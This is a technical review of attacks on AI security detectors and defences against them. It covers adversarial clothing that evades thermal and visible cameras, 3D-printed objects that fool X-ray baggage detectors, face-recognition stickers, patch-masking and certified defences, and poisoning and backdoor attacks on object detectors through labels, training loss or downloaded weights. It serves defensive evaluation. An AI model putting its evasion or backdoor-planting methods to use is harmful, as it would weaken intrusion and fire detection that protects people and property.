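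Zhu, Huang and colleagues built a computer model of a clothed person from real thermal photographs and optimised the arrangement of warm and cool areas on the clothing. They included photographs taken by day and night, indoors and outdoors, because the same coat looks different to a thermal camera at different times. The garment looked ordinary to the eye.

They then tested the clothing with eight volunteers and a FLIR thermal camera. For the main test, they took 6,000 images from 100 videos of the volunteers turning on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera. The detector was YOLOv9, which they had also used to design the clothing.

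In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked visible and thermal cameras at the same time. They designed separate clothing for different detectors, three of which combine visible and thermal images at different stages and two of which analyse only one kind each. Five volunteers walked in front of an iPhone and a FLIR thermal camera at distances of 2 to 15 metres, producing 5,220 pairs of images. The table gives the share of people the detectors missed, with a range across the five detectors for the second study.

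| | Simulation | Physical test |
|---|---|---|
| **Thermal only** | | |
| Ordinary clothing | 4.7% | 7.1% indoors, 8.4% outdoors |
| Random arrangement | 38.2% | 26.5% indoors, 23.0% outdoors |
| Optimised arrangement | 86.4% | 80.1% indoors, 76.9% outdoors |
| **Visible and thermal** | | |
| Ordinary clothing | 0.2–0.4% | 9.4–19.6% |
| Random arrangement | 0.2–15.6% | 8.8–21.5% |
| Optimised arrangement | 98.8–100% | 61.2–79.2% |

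Both studies include the necessary comparisons. The random arrangement is far less effective than the optimised one, so unusual clothing alone does not explain the result. In the second simulation, the detectors missed almost nobody in ordinary clothing, but with real cameras they missed up to a fifth of people dressed that way. The simulation was therefore too easy for the detectors as well as for the attack.

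A site with two separate detectors can raise the alarm if either one finds a person, so the clothing hides its wearer only when both fail on the same image. In the second study, the clothing evaded the visible-light detector in 61.2% of cases and the thermal one in 64.4%. The study reports these rates separately, so both detectors could have failed together in anywhere from 25.6% to 61.2% of cases, depending on how often their failures coincide.

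The thermal clothing also had practical limits. For a person facing the camera, success stayed above 78% between 3 and 8 metres and fell quickly beyond that. It also fell from 81% to 61% when standing volunteers crossed their arms. The attack worked less well outdoors, possibly in part because hot weather reduces the contrast between the clothing's warm and cool areas. Fog made little difference to the attack, which still succeeded in 75% of images, or to the camera, which can image people through it.

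Knowing the model made a large difference. Clothing designed for YOLOv9 alone hid its wearers from YOLOv8 in 50% of physical images and from the transformer-based detector DINO in only 19%. A second garment, designed against three detectors at once, none of which was YOLOv8 or DINO, hid its wearers from YOLOv8 in 68% of images and from DINO in 57%. An outsider who doesn't know the product can therefore still prepare a fairly effective attack with several similar models to practise on.

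At a perimeter fence, distance is probably the greater obstacle for an intruder. Thermal cameras often watch strips of ground much longer than 8 metres, so he would have to cross most of the strip before the clothing worked well. Inside a building, a camera may cover only a corridor or a room, so the test distances are much closer to normal use.

Dela Cruz and colleagues describe garments that attack both visible and thermal cameras and have heating that the wearer can switch on to change the thermal pattern. A guard watching a thermal screen at the entrance might notice nothing unusual, because the pattern appears only later, when the wearer turns on the heating.

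### X-ray screening

An X-ray scanner measures how much radiation passes through a bag. For a single material, the intensity behind the object is:

I = I₀ · e^(−μd)

I₀ is the X-ray intensity before the object, d is the object's thickness, and μ describes how strongly the material absorbs X-rays. If one layer lets half the radiation through, two identical layers let a quarter through, whatever their colour. The scanner's software adds artificial colours to indicate the type of material. A printed pattern barely shows in such an image because a thin film of ink absorbs almost no X-rays.

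In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) therefore optimised the shape of small objects instead of their colour. They first scanned samples of different materials and thicknesses and fitted a formula that predicts how each will look in the X-ray image. The formula let them work backwards from the detector's error to the object's shape. A second program searched by trial and error for effective positions in the bag. It could not place the objects over the prohibited item, because hiding a knife behind something opaque would not show that the model had made a mistake.

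For the physical test, the researchers 3D-printed 16 objects and packed them in bags alongside everyday belongings and cutting tools. Workers passed the bags through a commercial scanner of a type common at stations and airports, which produced 80 attacked images. The manufacturer keeps its detection software secret, so the researchers analysed the images with detectors they had trained themselves. The table gives the mAP of two of these detectors. DOAM is designed for X-ray images, and the researchers had used another version of it to design the objects.

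| Position of the objects | DOAM | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial objects | 91.4 | 95.4 |
| Best position found | 33.2 | 24.7 |
| Slightly shifted and rotated | 51.0 | 57.4 |
| Random position | 76.2 | 75.6 |

A passenger can place objects carefully, but the contents of a bag move when he carries it or lays it on the belt. Even a slight shift or rotation made the attack much less effective. With the objects in random positions, the detectors lost only 15 and 20 points. The results also varied by item. With the objects in their best positions, DOAM's average precision was 66 for scissors but only 18 for folding knives.

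The mAP can fall even when the detector still flags a knife, because the main version of the attack tries to make it give the wrong class. If the detector marks a folding knife as a utility knife, the screener still gets a warning. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a second version in simulation that aims to make the detector treat the item as background. It lowered DOAM's mAP less, to 38.8 instead of 23.1, but caused 1,632 missed items instead of 1,274, which would make it more useful to a smuggler.

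The first version also produced more false boxes with high confidence scores, which could lead a screener to open the bag. Even if the software marks nothing, the knife remains visible in the X-ray image, along with several oddly shaped objects. The attack's usefulness to a smuggler therefore depends on how closely screeners still examine images the software hasn't marked, which the experiment didn't test because it included no screeners.

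The detectors in this experiment date from 2023 or earlier and were trained on the researchers' own data. The results show that shape alone can mislead an X-ray detector, but not how often a particular airport's system would fail.

### Faces at a door

Unlike the detectors described so far, a face recognition system at a turnstile turns a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the list from the badge photograph. If the two are similar enough, the turnstile opens. An attacker who only wants to avoid recognition has to make his face less similar to his own stored photograph, but to get through the turnstile he has to match a specific other person's, which is usually much harder.

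A patch or sticker on the face can serve either purpose. Zhu, Huang and colleagues mention research that misled face recognition models, without access to their internals, by optimising both a sticker's pattern and its position on the face. Expectation over transformation applies here too, but with changes in head position, expression and light instead of distance and cloth folds.

Laboratory tests are more realistic for a turnstile than for a fence, because a person at a turnstile stands close to the camera, faces it and holds still, usually under constant indoor lighting. Attacks that work in the laboratory may therefore carry over better to doors than to yards. But the attacker also needs the other person's badge, and he can't test many stickers at the door without attracting attention. A guard or receptionist next to the turnstile would probably stop someone with a patterned sticker on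 his face, but an unstaffed side entrance has nobody to stop him.

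## Defences against physical attacks

Signed video doesn't protect against a printed pattern, so defences against physical attacks have to remove the pattern from the image, make the object detector less sensitive to it, or use evidence the pattern can't alter. *IPG* (2025) sorts patch defences into three groups: detecting and removing patches, training the detector on patched images, and certified defences.

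### Finding and masking a patch

A masking defence searches each image for regions that differ from ordinary photographs, then blacks out or repaints them before the image reaches the object detector. Jedi, for example, looks for regions where the pixel values are unusually unpredictable. NutNet uses a network trained to reconstruct blocks of clean images, so it reconstructs adversarial patches poorly. If an intruder wears a patch on his chest, the defence hides the patch but leaves his head, arms and legs visible to the detector.

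*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) repaints images with a diffusion model, which fills in missing parts of an image to match their surroundings. It lays a checkerboard of 32 by 32 squares over the image and regenerates the white squares from the black ones, then the black from the white. It compares the result with the original, sorts the pixels into those that changed little and those that changed a lot, and replaces only the second group.

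*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 defences on 11 detectors, using patches designed for each detector. The table combines its results with those of Ma and colleagues. All scores are average precision for detecting people, from 0 to 100, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The worst case is the lowest score for any combination of detector and attack.

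| Defence | Ma and colleagues: clean images | Under attack | Zheng and colleagues: under attack | Worst case | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 68.6 | 30.7 | – | – |
| SAC | 92.4 | 70.1 | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 94.2 | 83.4 | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 s |
| PAD | 93.9 | 87.2 | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 s |
| NutNet | 94.3 | 81.2 | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s |
| DisPatch | 95.1 | 89.3 | – | – | 0.32 s |

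The two teams used different attacks and detectors, so scores are comparable only within a column. The DisPatch time comes from Ma and colleagues, who used a powerful server.

Detectors lost little accuracy on clean images with these defences, and DisPatch even improved it. Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement to the diffusion model and the detectors being trained on the same collection of photographs. Images from a site's own cameras will rarely match that collection, so a buyer should not expect the same gain.

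Most of these defences are too slow for live video. NutNet could process about 14 images a second. *PatchBlock* (2026), a defence for small devices, took 0.33 seconds per image on a laptop and 1.38 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer that could sit next to a camera. The paper describes this as feasible for real-time use, but at the Jetson's speed the system would process only two or three images of an intruder who crosses the view in four seconds.

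Zheng and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks. SAC, which relies on a network that outlines patches, was easy to bypass, while PAD held up well. They attribute PAD's resistance to its complex segmentation model, which makes a useful gradient hard to obtain. This difficulty is weak evidence of robustness, as the failure of defensive distillation showed. The argument for Jedi is better because Jedi looks for a property that patches seem to need, so an attacker who suppresses this property also weakens the patch.

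Ma and colleagues attacked DisPatch by penalising patches that change when the diffusion model regenerates them. With the strongest penalty, the patch hardly worked even against undefended YOLOv3, which scored 85.7 instead of 49.8. With DisPatch, the score stayed at about 90. However, they added this penalty to an ordinary attack on the undefended detector. A stricter test would optimise the patch for its effect on the regenerated image, which is the only image the detector receives.

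Defences that learn what patches look like work less well against unfamiliar patterns. Detectors protected by SAC scored only 4.2 against AdvCloak, a clothing pattern missing from SAC's training data. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on much more varied data, still without AdvCloak, and the score rose to 71.3. Another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4. Patches that resemble natural pictures also escape masking more often, but they do less damage in the first place.

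In a physical test with 30 kinds of patch, Zheng and colleagues took 540 images at distances of up to 9 metres. Defences performed worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of directly facing the camera. PAD did worse than in the digital tests because it often misclassified people as patches and erased them. Ma and colleagues filmed a person wearing a printed patch about 30 centimetres wide. The patch hid the wearer from YOLOv3 in 80–100% of images without a defence and in 17–26% with DisPatch. They counted a person as hidden if the confidence score was 0.9 or lower, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 might still have raised the alarm in many of the images counted as hidden.

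Masking also helps, though less, against patches that create false boxes. On 873 photographs of such patches, DisPatch reduced the attack success rate from 42.4% to 24.8%, and NutNet reduced it to 25.0%. Detectors sometimes mistook PAD's blacked-out rectangles for objects.

Neither team tested fire or smoke, where masking could be dangerous. DisPatch always sorts the pixels into two groups, so it also repaints parts of images that contain no patch. If a thin plume of smoke lies in the group that changed a lot, the diffusion model might replace it with clear sky. A manufacturer who adds such a defence to a fire detector should measure how many real fires it removes from the images.

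### Training on patched images

Adversarial training also works with patches. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) trained the detector YOLOv10 on photographs in which each labelled person had a 25% chance of carrying a patch. On clean images, its average precision for people fell only from 0.59 to 0.58. With more patches, the detector might learn that a patch is part of a person and report people where there is only a patch.

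They then designed new patches against the hardened detector, trained it on those, and repeated this several times. In the simplest version, with one new patch per round, patches lowered average precision by a mean of 0.10 and a maximum of 0.16 compared with plain grey squares of the same size. Only about half the people in the test images carried a patch, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Training on all earlier patches together helped, but the hardened detectors recovered only part of the loss.

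The hardened detectors also helped the attacker in two of the four versions of the experiment, where patches from the second round did clearly more damage to 21 other, undefended detectors than patches from the first. Someone who buys a hardened product and extracts its model could therefore use it to prepare better attacks on other products. Each patch took only about three and a half hours to compute on a desktop computer.

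### Guarantees from masked copies

Certified patch defences analyse many copies of an image, each with a different part masked. The masks are chosen so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is, provided the patch does not exceed an assumed size. The defence therefore doesn't need to find the patch.

Suppose a model labels an image "person" or "empty yard", and it labels every masked copy of a clean image of an intruder "person". The intruder then puts on a patch. One mask covers the patch completely, so the copy with that mask is the same as it was without the patch and is still labelled "person". The patch may change the labels of the other copies, but it can't get every copy labelled "empty yard". If the software raises a warning whenever the labels disagree, no patch of the assumed size can hide the intruder without triggering the warning.

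This proof fails if a mask covers so much of a small or distant person that even the clean copy gets the wrong label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to some of these images, which earlier methods could not certify. A warning also doesn't restore the correct label. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking method that guarantees the correct label for images that already contain a patch when the system receives them. On a real site, the system has no clean copy for comparison.

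*CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed by calculating a set of masks that provably covers every possible patch position. It leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work, but security products analyse video and attackers choose the size of their patches.

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) presented the first general framework for guarantees against patches that hide objects from object detectors. It raises an alert when it finds signs of an object that no detector box covers. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) also recovers the hidden objects. It draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image and makes two copies for each line, with a different side covered in each. If a line separates the patch from enough of a hidden person, the detector can find the person in the copy where the patch is covered, and ObjectSeeker adds that box to the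 results. With 30 lines in each direction, this requires 120 extra runs of the detector per image, or 3,000 a second for video at 25 frames a second.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee holds against any adaptive attack within its assumptions, one of which is that each image contains only one patch. Ma and colleagues broke that assumption by putting a patch on every person, and Faster R-CNN scored 18.4 with ObjectSeeker and 51.0 without it. Zheng and colleagues used different settings and found that adding a second patch caused almost no loss, but ObjectSeeker still reached only about 69 with YOLOv3, compared with 84–87 for NutNet, which offers no guarantee.

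Estimates of the loss on clean images also differ. The survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues gives a loss of about 1% for ObjectSeeker. Ma and colleagues measured a drop from 96.3 to 88.6 with Faster R-CNN and from 94.5 to 91.6 with DETR.

These masks fail against camouflage that covers the whole body, because masking the pattern also masks the person. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* states a related result in its title. Sites concerned about such clothing need evidence from more than one image or sensor.

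### Confirmation over several images

Many products raise an alarm only if the detector reports the same event in several images. Suppose an alarm requires 5 positive images out of 8. If the detector recognises an intruder in each image with probability p, and the images are independent, the probability of an alarm is

P = Σ C(8, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 8

C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 8. With p = 0.9, the detector raises the alarm in 99.5% of cases. If a patterned jacket reduces p to 0.3, the probability of an alarm falls to 5.8%. The jacket therefore reduces the probability of detection in each image to a third of its original value, and the probability of an alarm to about a seventeenth.

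The same rule is very good at removing false alarms. The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that the detector wrongly reports a person in 5% of images of an empty yard.

| Positive images required out of 8 | Alarm for an ordinary intruder (p = 0.9) | Alarm for an intruder in the jacket (p = 0.3) | False alarm (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 99.9% | 74.5% | 5.7% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 44.8% | 0.58% |
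| 4 | 99.96% | 19.4% | 0.037% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 5.8% | 0.0015% |

Without an attack, all four rules detect almost every intruder, so a manufacturer who tests only ordinary intruders will choose the strictest one. The rules perform differently only under attack. The strictest rule can't distinguish a partly hidden person from a passing reflection when the signal is weak.

The longer an intruder or a fire stays in view, the more likely the detector is to raise an alarm. If the intruder in the jacket stays in view for 20 separate windows of 8 images, each with a 0.058 chance of an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.058)²⁰, or about 70%. At 25 images a second, that takes 6.4 seconds. A fire stays in view much longer. If a fire detector analyses one image a second and an attack reduces p, the chance of detection in each image, to 0.3, the alarm comes after 17 windows on average,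 a delay of a little over two minutes.

Neighbouring real images look alike, so they are not independent. In the extreme case, the jacket hides the intruder in either all 8 images or none. With p = 0.3, the chance of an alarm in one window is then 30% instead of 5.8%. The windows also resemble one another, so if the intruder faces the camera during the whole crossing, all 20 may fail together, and the chance of an alarm stays at 30% instead of rising to 70%. A reflection that fools the detector once may also persist for minutes, so the actual false alarm rate will be well above the figures in the table.

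A detector can also learn what an event looks like over time, instead of counting positive images. IFSEC Insider describes two kinds of network that Andreas Wellhausen of Bosch presented in 2021 for detecting smoke in video. The first combines a convolutional network with a long short-term memory network, which carries information from one image to the next. The second, called inflated 3D, uses filters that cover a small area of the picture over several images, so they can respond directly to drifting or spreading smoke.

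Both networks could make attacks with a motionless object harder, since a printed picture of smoke doesn't drift. But the summary mentions no attack tests and gives no accuracy figures. An attacker who knows such a network can calculate gradients through the whole sequence and use a screen to show a moving pattern. The networks might still help against attacks that hide a fire from a detector, because a patch beside the fire would have to suppress evidence of the smoke's movement as well as its appearance.

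Different events also need different evidence over time. SINTRA describes a fall detector that checks the angle of the torso and the speed of the hips, then waits for a set time before it reports a fall. Its detector for abandoned luggage tracks how far the owner has moved from the bag and for how long. An attacker would have to imitate the whole event to cause a false alarm, but if the tracker loses the owner or the bag, the software may never raise the alarm.

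### Either sensor or both

A second sensor helps only if the attack affects it less than the first and the alarm rule uses it well. Suppose each sensor normally misses 10% of intruders and reports an intruder in 1% of checks when nobody is there. Suppose also that the sensors' errors are independent and that an attack raises a sensor's miss rate to 70%.

| Alarm rule | Missed, no attack | Missed, one sensor attacked | Missed, two sensors attacked | False alarms |
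|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 1% | 7% | 49% | 2.0% |
| Both of two sensors | 19% | 73% | 91% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors | 2.8% | 13.6% | 53.2% | 0.03% |

If the alarm requires both sensors, an attacker can suppress it by defeating either one, so adding the second sensor helps him. If either sensor can trigger the alarm, he has to defeat both at the same moment, but the site gets almost twice as many false alarms as with a single sensor. Under this rule, he can also cause a false alarm by misleading only the weaker sensor. Three sensors allow a compromise between the two rules but cost more.

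An attacker can prepare for both visible and thermal cameras. The two-sensor clothing that Zhu, Zeng and colleagues designed would evade detection in 26–61% of cases if either detector can raise the alarm, and in 64–100% if both must agree, depending on how often the two detectors fail together. It also evaded detectors that combine the two images inside the model, so buying a product with both kinds of camera is not enough.

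Another defence, suggested by Dela Cruz and colleagues, is to treat disagreement between sensors as a sign of an attack. SINTRA proposes an investigation if a camera reports an intruder but radar and vibration sensors detect nothing. The opposite case, in which the fence vibrates but the camera reports nobody, matters more for missed detections. SINTRA also considers giving less weight to sensors that seem unreliable. This helps in fog, but it could worsen detection during an attack if the software relies on the compromised camera and discounts the vibration sensor.

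For the port of Kemi in Finland, SINTRA describes two cameras that watch the same fence from different viewpoints, along with microphones and sensors for vibration and approach. The software uses the cameras' known positions to project their detections onto a shared map of the ground. If both cameras detect a person at the same spot, the software treats the two detections as one event. Radar is the fallback when fog, snow, smoke or spray on the lens blocks the cameras' view.

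Overlapping cameras work best against an adversarial pattern on one side of the body, since an intruder can't face two opposite cameras at once. They add less protection against clothing with a pattern on all sides, especially if the cameras all run the same model. Running a different model on each camera would help, because attacks often transfer poorly between unrelated models. Vibration sensors and radar don't depend on the intruder's appearance, but wind or animals can set them off.

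A conventional smoke or heat detector complements a fire-detection camera well, because a printed pattern changes neither the air nor the temperature. However, Euro Security notes that heat detectors may respond too slowly. If the alarm requires both the camera and the heat detector, it will sound only when the slower one responds, and the site will lose the early warning it bought the camera to get. If either device can trigger the alarm, an attack on the camera can delay the alarm only until the conventional detector responds, though that may still take a while in a tall warehouse.

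### Verification and testing on site

SINTRA requires an authorised person to confirm critical responses such as alarms, gate closures and the dispatch of guards. If the software marks the part of the image that triggered the alert, that person can more easily trace a false alarm to a poster or pattern. Waiting for confirmation delays the response to a fire, so the site needs a time limit after which the alarm sounds automatically.

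To catch missed detections, people have to look at images that raised no alarm. A guard who views 40 cameras in turn for five seconds each returns to the same camera every 200 seconds, so an intruder who stays in view for ten seconds has only a 7.5% chance of appearing on his screen. Showing him every case in which the sensors disagree would use his time better. A site could alert the guard when either sensor detects something and trigger the automatic response only when both do.

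Tamper detection software can catch simpler attacks by comparing the current view with a stored one and reporting a camera that someone has covered, turned or sprayed. It could also report a new poster or sign in a view that normally stays the same. It will hardly help against adversarial clothing, because every person who walks past changes the picture, and a camera that reported them all would be useless.

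The last check is a test of the installed system. Dela Cruz and colleagues warn that many apparent improvements disappear with a different camera, distance or kind of object. For an intrusion detector, staff could cross the yard in ordinary clothes, then in clothes with a known adversarial pattern. They would repeat this for each type of camera, near and far, by day and at night, and with every defence switched on. They should count alarms, since the alarm rule can turn a small drop in detections into a large drop in alarms. Fire detectors need the same comparison, using safe test smoke with and without objects near the source.

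The number of trials limits what such a test can prove. If the alarm sounds in all 30 crossings, the true miss rate under those conditions could still be almost 10%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 crossings, with the alarm sounding in every one. Success against a published pattern is weak evidence of success against one that an attacker designs for the installed product, so the manufacturer should test that case with access to the model. After any change of camera, lens or software version, the site should repeat at least the crossings at the greatest distance and in the poorest light.

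## How poisoned data and models create hidden failures

Staff can test an installed detector by walking across a yard in ordinary clothes or in a known adversarial pattern to see how well it recognises them. This test can't rule out poisoning, because the attacker may have tied the failure to an object that no tester would think to carry. The attacker does most of the work before the product is installed, and on site may need only that object, which can look ordinary. An adversarial patch, by contrast, requires no tampering with training, but it has to exploit weaknesses the model already has.

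### Where an attacker can get in

A manufacturer training a smoke detector needs thousands of images, but its own cameras rarely film a fire. It will probably combine public collections with footage from customers and pictures from the web. Nemo, a public collection for detecting wildfire smoke, shows how outside images enter training data. To build it, Yazdi and colleagues (2022) extracted frames from camera footage, drew boxes around the smoke and later graded its density. Their first models raised many false alarms on difficult images without smoke. According to Ide and Yang, the team added 260 smoke-free background images, picked at random from the internet, and 116 collages of images with and without smoke.

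Nemo is not known to have been poisoned, and adding background images is a sensible way to reduce false alarms. The 260 images still show a possible entry point for an attacker, who could publish landscape photographs containing a particular marker and hope that a developer downloads them. This is very unlikely to work if developers pick images at random from the whole internet. It is more likely to work if they use a predictable search term, or a fixed list of web addresses whose content the attacker can replace after someone has checked it.

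Next, somebody has to label the images by drawing boxes around objects. This is slow, so a manufacturer may hire an outside firm to do it. A dishonest annotator can delete the box around a person or change its class without altering the image. Some developers use a ready-made model to draw the boxes, and then have to trust that model too.

Most manufacturers don't train a detector from scratch but download pretrained weights and continue training on their own images. The code repository of *Nemo* offers smoke-detection models for this purpose, along with some of the data and instructions for further training. If an attacker could replace a file of pretrained weights with a poisoned version, everyone who downloaded it afterwards would get the poisoned version.

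Training often runs on rented computers or at an outside service. Someone with access there can change the loss function that training minimises, which gives them more control over the model than altering images or labels alone.

After delivery, an update can replace the weights in every camera of a product line, so an attacker inside the supplier's release process doesn't need to touch the training data. However, a later version trained on different data may lose the hidden behaviour, so an attacker who poisons a product once can't be sure the attack will keep working.

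Anyone who appears on camera can influence the training of a detector that keeps learning on site. Suppose guards mark each alert as important or harmless, and the software retrains on their answers every month. An attacker could send people in identical orange jackets past the fence on innocent errands until the guards have marked dozens of alerts as harmless. The software might then learn to ignore people in orange jackets.

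### General damage, targeted errors and backdoors

The crudest form of poisoning makes a model worse at everything. Assigning random labels to a fifth of the training images may do this, but the manufacturer will probably notice the problem in ordinary testing and delay the product rather than release it with a hidden failure.

A targeted error affects one kind of event and needs no trigger. Suppose an annotator deletes the boxes from all training images of black smoke. The manufacturer then tests the detector on 1,000 smoke images, 30 of which show black smoke. A clean model would find the smoke in 900 images, including 27 of those 30. If the poisoned model misses all black smoke, the detection rate falls from 90% to 87.3%. The manufacturer could easily mistake this for normal variation unless it counts black smoke separately. If the annotator also deleted the boxes from the test images,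 the test wouldn't count these misses as errors.

A backdoor leaves even the results for black smoke unchanged, because the model fails only when the trigger is present. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has no reason to include it. A targeted error will eventually appear in normal use, when something burns with black smoke, but a backdoor with a rare trigger may stay hidden for the life of the product.

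### How training creates a backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants a detector to overlook anyone who wears a yellow square. He takes some of the training images that show people, adds a yellow square to each person's clothing and deletes the boxes around them. The developer then trains the detector as usual. The training looks for the weights θ that minimise the total loss over both kinds of image:

Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean images + Σ L(f(x′), y′) over the poisoned images

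Here f is the detector with weights θ, x is a clean image and y is its correct list of boxes. The image x′ contains the trigger, and y′ is the list of boxes that the attacker has altered. A detector that ignored the square would do well on the clean images, but its output for every poisoned image would fail to match y′. The detector can reduce the loss further by learning to associate the square with the absence of people.

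An invented detector with two features illustrates this. The feature a is 1 if the image contains the shape of a person, and t is 1 if it contains the yellow square. After training on the poisoned data, the detector calculates the score s = 6a − 8t − 3. The formula from the earlier linear example converts this score to a probability, and the alarm threshold is again 0.5.

| Scene | a | t | Score | Probability of a person |
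|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in ordinary clothes | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Empty yard | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Person with the yellow square | 1 | 1 | −5 | 0.007 |

The weight of −8 has no effect on an image without the square. The detector therefore gives the same answers in every clean test as one without a backdoor. In a real network, the backdoor behaviour is spread over many of the millions of weights, so nobody can find it by reading through them. The match on clean images is also less exact than in the example, and some backdoors lower accuracy by a few points.

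A manufacturer could discover this attack by comparing labels with images, since a visible person without a box looks like a mistake. Other attacks leave every label correct. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that puts triggers in the background of training images, where there is nothing to label. The model learns to associate the trigger with the absence of an object, and later fails to detect an object that carries it.

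This is harder to discover but also less reliable. When Dunnett and colleagues tested the method on three detectors, it hid only 32–38% of objects. Varying the size of the triggers during training raised this to 55–80%, but lowered one detector's mAP on clean images from 50.4 to 38.5. For a smoke detector, the natural place for such triggers would be smoke-free background images, which correctly have no boxes.

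### What a backdoor can do to the boxes

*BadDet* (2022) defined four effects that a backdoor can have on an object detector, and later work has largely adopted them. The right-hand column shows what each effect would mean for an alarm system.

| Effect | When the trigger appears | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Object generation | The detector draws a box of a chosen class around the trigger | False alarm in an empty yard |
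| Regional misclassification | An object next to the trigger gets a chosen class | The site's rules ignore an intruder marked as a dog |
| Global misclassification | All objects in the image get a chosen class | One trigger covers a whole group of intruders |
| Object disappearance | The detector draws no box around an object | Missed detection |

*ODPure* (2026) notes that the bounding box remains accurate in a misclassification. Whether the wrong label helps an intruder therefore depends on the site's alarm rules. An intruder labelled "dog" would still set off the alarm under a rule that reports any moving object in a marked zone, but not under one that reports only people.

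False alarms are easier to cause with object generation than with the patches described earlier, which a person had to carry. According to *BadDet*, the trigger can appear at a random position and the detector will report it as an object. An attacker could place a small object in the camera's view as the trigger and leave. But the detector draws its bounding box around that object, so an operator who looks closely would soon find the cause.

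More recent backdoors affect the whole scene. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes Detector Collapse, an attack in which one backdoor can invent, misclassify and hide objects at the same time. This would be obvious to an operator watching the screen, but if nobody watches until an alarm sounds, hiding every object at once could go unnoticed.

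### Three attacks that assume different access

Research on backdoors often assumes that the attacker can do almost anything during training. Three recent experiments give the attacker different levels of control. In *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is an annotator who can change only labels. In Dunnett and colleagues' experiment, the attacker controls the training process, for example as an outside training service. In *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a malicious supplier who builds the whole model and publishes it for others to download. The table gives each experiment's results for hiding objects.

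| | Zhao and colleagues | Dunnett and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Labels only | Data and training process | Data, training and finished model |
| Share of images poisoned | 1.5% | 50% | 70% |
| Detectors | YOLOv3, YOLOv8 | FCOS, Faster R-CNN, DINO, YOLOv5 | DETR |
| Trigger | Umbrella held over a person | Small blue square | Mug |
| Success in digital tests | – | 97–98% on everyday photographs, without YOLOv5 | 91%, averaged over many positions |
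| Success in physical tests | 95–99.7% of video frames | 60–85% of traffic signs | No physical test |

The large shares in the last two columns matter less than they seem to, because an attacker who controls the training doesn't have to hide the poisoned images. The buyer receives only the finished model. A dishonest annotator, however, has to keep his changes rare enough to survive spot checks.

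#### An umbrella as a trigger

The trigger in the attack by Zhao and colleagues is a relation between two objects, an umbrella over a person's head. They searched the 118,287 training photographs of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, using only the existing bounding boxes. They selected 1,779 photographs in which the umbrella's box extended past the person's on both sides and covered its upper edge. Without changing any pixels, they deleted the labels of the people under the umbrellas or, for a separate misclassification attack, changed them to "stop sign".

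On clean images, the mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell by at most 0.9 points and rose slightly for one of the four poisoned models, so a manufacturer would hardly notice the change. For the physical test, the researchers filmed nine videos with a phone. In six, they varied the light, the viewing angle and the distance, from 1 to 17 metres, and the detectors missed the person in 98.8% and 99.7% of frames on average. In the other three, they used different people and umbrellas and changed how the umbrella was held, which reduced the averages to 95–96%.

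These success rates are very high, but the nine videos contain only 17,100 frames at 60 frames a second, which is less than five minutes of footage. The umbrella also covers part of the person, which may itself cause some missed detections, and the researchers report no results for an untampered detector on the same videos. The three videos with varied poses partly address this concern, because the detectors missed the person in only 0.5% and 1.6% of frames on average when the umbrella was in the picture but not over the person's head.

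An intruder can carry an umbrella without arousing suspicion, but ordinary visitors carry them too. At a site with this backdoor, the detector would miss visitors with umbrellas whenever it rained, and a guard might eventually notice. A rarer object would avoid this problem, but the training images may not contain enough examples of it. Zhao and colleagues could not add any images, and their attack became reliable only when at least 0.9% of the training images contained the trigger.

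In COCO, 0.9% is about 1,060 images. For the 2,704 wildfire images that Ide and Yang used for training, 0.9% would be 24 images, less than a tenth of the number collected from the internet for Nemo. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute number matters. If the share matters, small collections of smoke images are much easier to poison than large general ones.

#### A penalty built into the training

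Dunnett and colleagues changed the loss as well as the data. Whenever the detector draws a box that overlaps an object with the trigger, their method adds a penalty:

−log(1 − σ(z − τ))

Here z is the box's raw score for the object's true class, τ is a limit the attacker sets, and σ converts their difference into a number between 0 and 1. The penalty is 0.11 when this number is 0.1, 2.3 when it is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.99. When the trigger is present, training therefore heavily penalizes any confident, correct answer. The labels determine the replacement answer, which can be another class or no object.

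On everyday photographs, this attack hid 97–98% of objects from three detectors. An earlier attack that altered only the training data hid 29% from FCOS, 44% from Faster R-CNN and 98% from DINO. The new attack lowered FCOS's clean mAP only from 39.2 to 38.0, but it lowered DINO's from 50.4 to 44.4. A buyer who knows how well an untampered DINO can score might notice the six-point loss.

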